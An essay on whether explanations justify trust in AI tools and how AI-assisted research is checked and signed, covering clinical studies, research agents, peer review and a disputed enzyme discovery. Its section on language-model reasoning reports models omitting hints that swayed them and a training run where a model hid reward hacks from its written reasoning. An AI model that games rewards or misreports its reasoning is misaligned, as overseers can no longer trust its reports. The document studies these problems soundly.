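Oh's two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. In both, Oh allows explanations to supply hypotheses but requires outside evidence before anyone accepts them. The later paper is stricter about what counts as justification. In the diabetes study, researchers used the explanation to decide where to look, and the measurements justified the claim. Oh admits that he hasn't said how scientists should decide when an explanation's limits are acceptable. This gap matters less for a hypothesis that is quick to test than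 for one that would take years of laboratory work.

### Whether explanations should make people check less

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a doctor's trust in a diagnostic tool, although people often say that explanations make AI more trustworthy. By their standard for justified trust, an explanation would have to give the user a good reason to check less, but a doctor who studies the explanation for each output is checking the tool more. Test results show how reliable the tool is, and an explanation doesn't add to that evidence. A doctor would be wrong to prefer an explainable model tested on a few cases to an unexplainable one that had succeeded on a larger and more varied set. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but the new test results, not the explanations, then justify trusting the improved tool.

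On one view, explanations can support a patient's trust in the doctor and the tool together. In one example, a dermatologist disagrees with a classifier that is usually more accurate than he is. He looks at the pixels that most influenced the classifier's output, finds them nowhere near the mole, and goes with his own diagnosis. Because the doctor doesn't fully trust the tool, the patient has reason to trust the two together.

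One large experiment suggests that explanations often don't help doctors catch an AI model's errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave case descriptions to 457 hospital clinicians, who got 73% of the diagnoses right without AI. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which should have revealed that the biased model was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

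Ferrario and Loi suggested using explanations as a stand-in for the reliability of a doctor and a tool together, because that reliability is hard to measure. Jabbour's team measured it for written cases, and explanations proved a poor stand-in. Better heat maps or training might change the result, but until someone shows that they do, patients have little reason to feel safer because their doctor's software comes with explanations.

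### Reasons that language models write

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. The model takes this text as input while producing the answer, so the text can affect the answer and isn't strictly an explanation after the fact. But it can also leave out other things that affected the answer. If the user asks for reasons afterwards, the model produces new text, which may have even less to do with how it got the answer.

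In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and so on. That explanation correctly justifies the answer but misdescribes how the model reached it.

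Whether this matters depends on how a reader uses the explanation. A reader who wants to check the sum can follow the school method and ignore the model's inner workings. A reader who wants to know what the model did, perhaps to judge how it will do on longer sums, would be misled. The same applies to research agents. A reader can check a derivation step by step, whoever wrote it, but "I chose this test because the data were skewed" is a report of what the agent did, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it.

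Researchers usually test a model's account of its own reasoning by adding something to the prompt that changes its answer, then checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that are now long out of date. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Of the 426 such arguments the researchers read, one mentioned the influence.

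Later models did better, though not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of questions without hints, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether it is smaller. They looked for pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both questions and argued for it each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

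Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable in Chen's study and almost perfect in Arcuschin's, probably because the studies measured different things. Arcuschin's team could detect only reasoning that led to contradictory answers, but a model can follow a hint without mentioning it and still give consistent answers. Chen's figures are the better guide to whether a model will mention everything that influenced it.

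Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the proportion of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

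Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, taking the 26% at face value, 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen fewer mentions of hacking and concluded that training was going well.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode shows that a developer can make reasoning less faithful without meaning to, though a single small run doesn't show how often the reasoning of released models is misleading.

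Some models can also change what their reasoning contains when asked to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. A high score weakens one reason for believing a model's reasoning, which is that the model couldn't have left things out, but it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

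A record of the commands a research agent ran is much better evidence of what it did than the agent's own summary. If the agent tried nine analyses and reported only the last, the record will still contain the other eight. It won't show why the agent chose the last one, though the earlier results may suggest a reason.

### How people explain themselves

People are not very good at explaining their own choices after the fact either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all of them denied that it had influenced them. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive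 of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. Sometimes the experimenters had secretly swapped it for the photograph of the rejected face. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen that face.

Scientists' accounts of their own work are partly reconstructions too. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in 1963 that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to a discovery, because they present observations before ideas. Kekulé published the structure of benzene about 25 years before he told the story of his dream, so the story may be partly a reconstruction.

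Babic and colleagues use a distinction from the philosophy of action to help show when this matters. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. They say an American appeals court reviewing a trial doesn't try to work out the trial judge's true motives, only whether the stated reasons are sound. They think methods such as LIME are supposed to give motivating reasons but give normative ones at most.

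This supports Peters's comparison of opaque models with opaque human minds, at least when a language model has produced a sound and checkable argument. It doesn't help much when a model gives only a classification, with no argument to check.

A scientist who gives a reason is also expected to apply it to similar cases. If a radiologist says she diagnosed Alzheimer's disease because of plaques in a certain region, then calls another scan with the same plaques normal, her colleagues can ask what the difference is, and she has to find one or change her mind about one of the patients. A language model will also generate an answer to that question, but the answer may be plausible text with no connection to either output, and it may be different the next time. In Arcuschin's pairs, for example, the models generated arguments for one answer that were not constrained by the arguments they had generated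 just before.

Questioning works less well when a scientist wants to mislead, or when she sincerely gives reasons that had nothing to do with her judgement. AI tools have an advantage here because, as Oh points out, researchers can examine them far more systematically than they can examine a person. They can edit the plaques out of 1,000 scans, run the classifier again on each and count how often the diagnosis changes. A radiologist given the same test would remember some of the scans, get tired, and probably guess what the experiment was about.

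## Who checks AI-assisted research and who answers for it

A test of a classifier on 1,000 edited scans can protect people only if researchers run it. Most AI-assisted results depend on both the tool and the person using it, so readers need to know what the person did as well as how good the tool is.

### What researchers do

Scientists are using AI more and worrying about it more. In a 2025 survey of 2,430 researchers by the publisher Wiley, 84% said they used AI in their work, up from 57% a year earlier. The share who worried about hallucinations rose from 51% to 64% over the same year. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily check its output. In another 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 office workers to describe tasks they had done with AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence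 in themselves reported thinking more critically.

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) observed fifteen researchers, eleven of them doctoral students, who thought aloud while using AI tools on video calls lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The participants began with a tool of their own choice and a paper close to their field. They then identified lines of research with Research Rabbit, which maps how papers cite each other, and followed one up with Elicit, which uses language models to find and summarise papers. After judging some of Elicit's summaries, they discussed whether such tools would fit into their own projects.

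All 15 relied partly on signs of reputation, such as a familiar author, a high citation count or a good journal, to judge papers. Eight also checked details by hand, sometimes looking up the same names, dates and citations several times. Ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as getting an overview of a topic. Seven complained that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a question had a clear answer, and one of them had stopped using the tools after too many confident answers with little support.

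Recognizing a paper's author is a reason to believe the paper, but it's a poor check on an AI summary of it, because the summary may misreport the paper or cite it for something it doesn't discuss. One neuroscience student said she had received a citation that was surely real but unrelated to her question.

The study is small, and the researchers in it knew they were being recorded, so they may have checked more than usual. Most of the doctoral students had also learned to do research before AI tools were common, unlike future students. The counts measure how many people did something, not how many errors they caught.

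Errors in published papers suggest that some authors check very little. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Only about 1% of the papers were affected, but an invented reference is one of the easiest errors to catch, since a search takes a minute, and both the authors and the referees had missed these.

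### How often people catch a tool's errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms and showed them grades that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested grade was right, the radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the most experienced were correct only 45% of the time. Doctors in Jabbour's experiment were also misled by a biased model, even when they saw heat maps that should have exposed the bias.

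A person who checks a tool can make its results worse. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 scans. A doctor reviews its answers, corrects 5 of the 10 mistakes, and wrongly changes 8 of the 90 correct answers. Together they get 87 right, three fewer than the classifier alone. The doctor helps only if she corrects more answers than she wrongly changes. This gets harder as tools improve. If the classifier were right on 99 scans, she would have to correct the one mistake and change none of the correct answers to improve the result.

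Ferrario and colleagues use the word complementarity for cases where a team makes fewer errors than either partner would alone. In symbols,

*L*(team) < min(*L*(person), *L*(AI)),

where *L* is the error on a given set of cases. They propose treating past successes of this kind as evidence that the person and the tool form a reliable process for that task. But the inequality only compares. Two bad partners can satisfy it by being slightly less bad together, and a team can satisfy it overall while doing worse on one group of patients. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the right answers, so it can't tell a doctor whether to overrule the classifier on the scan in front of her.

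They also want researchers to report how much effort the improvement required from the tool's users. If a doctor has to study every scan as carefully as she did before, the tool has saved her no effort, though her patients may still be better off.

### Audits of research agents

Checking a research agent is a bigger job than checking a classifier, because one run can produce hundreds of claims. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues introduced one such agent in *Kosmos* (2025). It works for up to 12 hours on a dataset and a research goal, and on average it reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in its final report cites either the code or a paper. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports:

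| Kind of statement | Number checked | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines these | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate at interpretation, the part readers are most likely to remember. Its accuracy there was measured on only 19 statements, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Kosmos's developers also chose the three reports, and the models behind such agents have improved a lot since 2025.

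A conclusion that depends on many claims can be unreliable even when each claim is very likely to be right. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each claim to have about a 99.5% chance of being right.

The chance that all ten claims are right changes if their errors aren't independent. It is 95% if the claims are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they depend on the same data file, and 50% if no two errors ever occur together. So a reader who knows only that each claim has a 95% chance of being right should put the chance that all ten are right between 50% and 95%.

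At Kosmos's accuracy rates, a conclusion that needed three results from data analysis, two claims from the literature and one interpretation would have all six right about 24% of the time (0.855³ × 0.821² × 0.579). Real arguments are usually less fragile, because some claims support each other and a small mistake may not matter. But the calculation shows how a report can be mostly accurate and still reach the wrong conclusion.

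The calculation also helps someone decide what to check. If she confirms three of the ten claims beyond doubt, the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to 70%. She would gain more by starting with the claims most likely to be wrong, which for Kosmos would be the interpretations.

Some faults don't appear in the finished paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) recounts how Luo and colleagues (2025) examined two open-source systems that automate whole machine-learning studies. They looked for four faults: choosing benchmarks that flatter the method, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and running many experiments but reporting only the best. Readers could easily miss these faults in the papers, and finding them required the logs and code from the whole run.

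An AI agent's paper can also be sound but take its ideas from earlier work without credit. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging it. Most referees don't look for copying so deliberately and would probably have found less.

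### Cheap to produce and costly to check

Until recently, writing even a bad paper took weeks of work and some training. This barrier kept many bad papers from being written. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, scientific publishing depended on it, though no one had planned it that way. AI has made plausible papers much easier to write but not correspondingly easier to check.

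When more unreliable papers are submitted, they make up a larger share of accepted papers, even if referees judge as well as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that referees reject 70% of unreliable papers and 20% of sound ones. If a field receives 1,000 sound papers and 250 unreliable ones, the referees accept 800 and 75, so about 9% of accepted papers are unreliable. If unreliable submissions then rise to 1,000, the referees accept 300 of them, and the share rises to 27%. In practice, referees would also have more papers to read and less time for each. Some already seem to be handing the work to AI. Ma cites a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

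Good writing also used to be some evidence of careful work. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Papers in more complex language were more likely to be published eventually if they were written without AI, but less likely if they showed signs of AI writing. A referee who still gives credit for sophisticated prose may therefore be favouring weaker papers.

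The preprint server arXiv has responded by restricting submissions. In October 2025, its computer-science section stopped accepting survey articles that hadn't passed peer review, because language models had made them so easy to write. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose to 42,152 in October despite the cap, according to Times Higher Education.

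One month isn't long enough to judge the cap on submissions per person, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But the cap has little effect if most people were already submitting fewer papers than it allows, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit. It also restricts a careful researcher with three good papers more than a careless one with two bad ones. Checking papers properly would take far more work. At one working day per paper, October's submissions alone would occupy about 2,000 people for a month.

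Mo thinks the gap between what AI agents produce and what people can check will grow enormously. If the length of the tasks that agents can do keeps doubling every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays constant, the gap will widen by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. This calculation wrongly treats longer tasks as if they were more papers, and it assumes that AI won't help with checking.

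Ma doubts that better AI would be enough to solve the problem of unreliable papers. Ma cites tests in which AI systems missed most of the serious errors in papers, and argues that paper mills will keep using whatever is cheap as long as plausible papers bring rewards. The test results may already be out of date. In physics, a model's answers have exposed mistakes in specialists' solutions, and agents can now reanalyse a dataset in hours, which would take human teams months.

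AI has probably made some kinds of checking much faster, such as looking up references, rerunning code and redoing calculations. It does less to speed up new measurements. A model can propose a million antibiotics in the time a laboratory takes to test a hundred, and rereading the proposals won't show which of them kill bacteria. The gap between what has been proposed and what has been checked is therefore likely to last longest where checking requires an experiment.

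### Illusions of understanding

People may also check too little because they think they understand more than they do. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), starting from research showing that people often mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own. In a 2016 experiment by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, people who read that scientists had explained a new phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had learned nothing about the explanation.

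Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to encourage three such illusions in scientists:

- Explanatory depth: a scientist whose model predicts something well thinks she understands it better than she does.
- Exploratory breadth: she thinks she is considering every hypothesis worth testing, when she is considering only those that AI tools can test.
- Objectivity: she thinks that a tool has no point of view, or that it represents everyone's, when it reflects the people and data that shaped it.

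They worry most that if everyone in a whole field uses similar tools, approaches that don't suit the tools will die out, and nobody will be left to notice what the field is missing. Scientists could then produce more research but understand less.

There is now some evidence for the first illusion. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT. They solved about three more problems than people usually do without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but did 17% worse than them in a later exam where no one had a chatbot. They didn't realise they had learned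 less.

A third group in Bastani's experiment used a version that gave hints instead of answers. These pupils did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without a chatbot. So the harm seems to depend on how people use the tool. Neither study involved scientists working on their own subjects, and scientists may be better at noticing that they don't understand something. For instance, the mathematicians who trained a network on knots used it to work out a theorem that they could then prove and explain.

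In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning, published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research. This fits Messeri and Crockett's prediction, although the narrowing is small. It also doesn't show that scientists are under an illusion, since they may knowingly choose topics with plenty of data.

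The illusion of objectivity is harder to test, but Sloman and Rabb's experiment suggests that the first illusion isn't special to AI, since people also feel that they understand things because a human expert does. But a human expert may ask an awkward question. Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Guarantee*, point out that a chatbot adjusts to the user's assumptions, while a scientist's colleagues raise objections that she can't remove by rewording her instructions.

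### Who signs

In early 2023, a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author. *Nature*, *Science* and the main bodies that advise journals on ethics soon ruled this out, arguing that an author has to answer for the work, which a program can't do. The usual rules now make human authors responsible for everything in a paper and require them to disclose any substantial use of AI. One exception was Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as first author.

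Few authors seem to follow the disclosure rules. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025) found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had a policy on AI. Of the 75,000 papers published from 2023 onwards that they searched, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI. Many authors may have used AI only to tidy their English and thought it not worth mentioning. But when so few papers disclose AI use, a reader can't conclude from a missing disclosure that the authors did the analysis themselves.

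In November 2026, 36 early-career geoscientists published the open letter *The Human Guarantee*. They want people to oversee AI critically, without restricting it to minor tasks, and to answer for every scientific claim, whether or not AI helped to produce it. They think authors who used AI for something important should state which tools and versions they used, what for, and how they checked the outputs, while a simpler statement would do for language editing.

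The letter is most persuasive about incentives. A young researcher who spends a month checking her results will publish less than a colleague who doesn't, and may lose a job to him. Zaccagnino and colleagues therefore want universities to give people time for reviewing and to count it towards promotion, whether or not the review is favourable. They also want candidates for degrees and jobs to explain and defend their work aloud, partly without AI. This would test fairly well whether someone understands a paper she has signed, but it would take a lot of examiners' time.

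The word "guarantee" is too strong for what the letter offers, as its signatories partly admit when they write that authorship can't ensure that every conclusion will remain correct. A signature can still show that somebody has accepted certain duties.

### Answering for work that nobody could check

A scientist who publishes the results of a Kosmos run can't read the 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code behind them without losing the time the run saved her. Reading the code alone would take 70 hours at ten lines a minute. Whether she can answer for the results without reading all of this depends on what answering for them requires.

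Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, set out a necessary condition for presenting a claim *g* as scientifically justified:

*P*(*g*) = 1 ⟹ *V*(*g*) = 1 and *R*(*g*) ≠ ∅.

*P*(*g*) = 1 means that someone presents the claim as justified, *V*(*g*) = 1 means that people have completed the checks it requires, and *R*(*g*) is the set of people who take responsibility for it. *O*(*g*) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the work AI did. The condition does not depend on *O*(*g*), so a claim produced entirely by an agent can meet it and one produced entirely by people can fail it.

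The responsible person needn't be able to repeat every step, but Stoyanov and Ilieva say she must understand the essential chain of evidence and inference and be ready to explain, defend or reconsider it. This requirement is reasonable for an agent's report, which contains an argument. Its meaning is less clear for a deep network's output, where the only chain available may depend on the network's test results. The biologist can take responsibility for a claim about her pocket by explaining how often AlphaFold is right about pockets, but only if understanding those results is enough.

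Treating *V* as either 0 or 1 also hides most of the difficulty. A scientist who has confirmed three claims out of ten has done some checking, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough. For Stoyanov and Ilieva, the answer depends on the kind of claim. In practice, each field would need its own conventions, as it does for statistical significance.

Answering for a result can mean three things. A scientist may vouch for it, saying that she has examined the grounds and found them good. She may accept the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. Or she may undertake to investigate any doubts about it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors mainly requires the third. Under its rules, each author must agree to make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved. The rules have to take this form because, as Hardwig's physicists showed, no author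 of a large collaboration's paper can check all of it.

Someone can promise to investigate work she couldn't have checked in advance, if there are records to examine, and she can accept blame for it. But her willingness to be blamed is weak evidence that the work is right, especially if errors rarely come to light. Blaming her may also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A doctoral student whose supervisor expects ten AI-assisted papers a year could easily end up in that position.

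Vouching is different, because a researcher can honestly vouch only for claims whose grounds she has examined. Seismologists use deep-learning models to pick out the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings, and *The Human Guarantee* describes how to check the results. Researchers can check whether picks from different stations are consistent, compare them with catalogues that people have reviewed, and look through recordings, including stretches where the model picked nothing. A seismologist who has done this can't vouch for each of a million picks, but she can vouch for a more modest claim, for example that the model missed about 4% of arrivals in the sample she inspected and that her conclusion would hold even if the error rate were twice that.

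A person can answer for work she couldn't fully check if she claims no more than her checks support. This doesn't satisfy Koskinen, who wants somebody to be able to state the tool's criteria, but it gives readers someone to question about the choice of tool, the tests and the wording of the claim.

### Records and maps of the argument

Mo thinks recorded workflows can do some of what accountability does among people. Scientists accept a colleague's explanations without being able to look inside his head because he has a reputation to lose, and others can punish him for misconduct and ask him follow-up questions. None of this works on an AI agent, so Mo wants software to automatically record every prompt, output, model version and setting, and which data led to which conclusion. Software would then run routine checks on the whole record, while people would inspect random samples and anything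 that looked odd, and review the most important claims in full.

Reading an agent's log works well in place of asking what it did, but it is a poor substitute for punishment, which works partly by making people careful beforehand. An agent has nothing to lose when someone reads its log, although its developers and users do. Training an agent on its own record could even backfire. In the Google training run that Dragan and Popa described, an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning led it to mention a smaller share of the shortcuts it took.

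Reviewers also have to find the faults. Suppose an agent gets 10 of the 200 separate tasks in a run wrong. A reviewer who inspects 20 at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one mistake, and will miss most of the rest. She would do better if she knew which tasks the conclusion depended on.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that breaks the argument into claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows how these support or contradict one another. Ma adapted the idea from projects in Lean, where mathematicians divide a long proof into small statements that different people can work on. Ma argues that authors have something like this structure in mind but lose much of it when they turn it into prose, so every reader has to reconstruct it. With a blueprint, a statistician could find the claim that needs statistical expertise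 and check only that.

A blueprint lists the claims that a paper's conclusion depends on, so several people can divide up the checking. But outside mathematics, no program can confirm that a piece of evidence supports a claim. An AI could also write a tidy blueprint for a bad paper as easily as it wrote the paper, and a blueprint wouldn't expose invented data or omitted evidence. It mostly helps readers who are willing to check but don't know where to start.

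### The dispute over an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but the company said Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. The repeats look like part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what the new system does.

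In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the team gave Claude one brief, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent was looking at raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats and searched the literature before filing its report.

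Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre told CNN his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding." Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently done a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, had used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers who object say they have studied these structures since 2022.

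Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied much more on existing knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin made a similar point, noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude wasn't trained on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks something new did happen, because an agent took a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

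Anyone with the sequences can count the repeats, so their existence doesn't depend on who saw them first. If Mestre found them independently, that is a little extra evidence that the pattern is worth attention. But *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, also concludes that language models can notice anomalies and start discoveries by themselves. That conclusion depends on the record of who did what, so the record is needed as evidence as well as for assigning credit.

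The paper cites session transcripts showing that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA. Transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the 21.5 hours. They don't show what the biologists already knew when they wrote the brief, or what was in the model's training data. Different records bear on each possibility:

| Possibility | Records that would help to settle it | Who has them |
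|---|---|---|
| Claude noticed the repeats during the search | Session transcripts | Anthropic |
| The biologists steered it towards them | The brief, any earlier trial runs, the team's notes | Anthropic |
| Claude learned of them from Mestre's chats | Training data and access logs | Anthropic |
| Mestre had already found the same system | His dated drafts and analyses | Mestre |

Anthropic holds most of these records and also has the most to gain from the claim that Claude worked alone. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company to describe its own files accurately, though its interest in the claim is no reason to think the claim false. Mestre's position is similar on a smaller scale, since only he can compare his unpublished drafts with the paper. Two of the 15 researchers in Gautam and Choi's study raised concerns about what AI companies do with users' data, and one of them feared that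 a company might train on unpublished ideas typed into a prompt. An auditor accepted by both sides could compare the drafts, the brief and the training records without either side publishing them.
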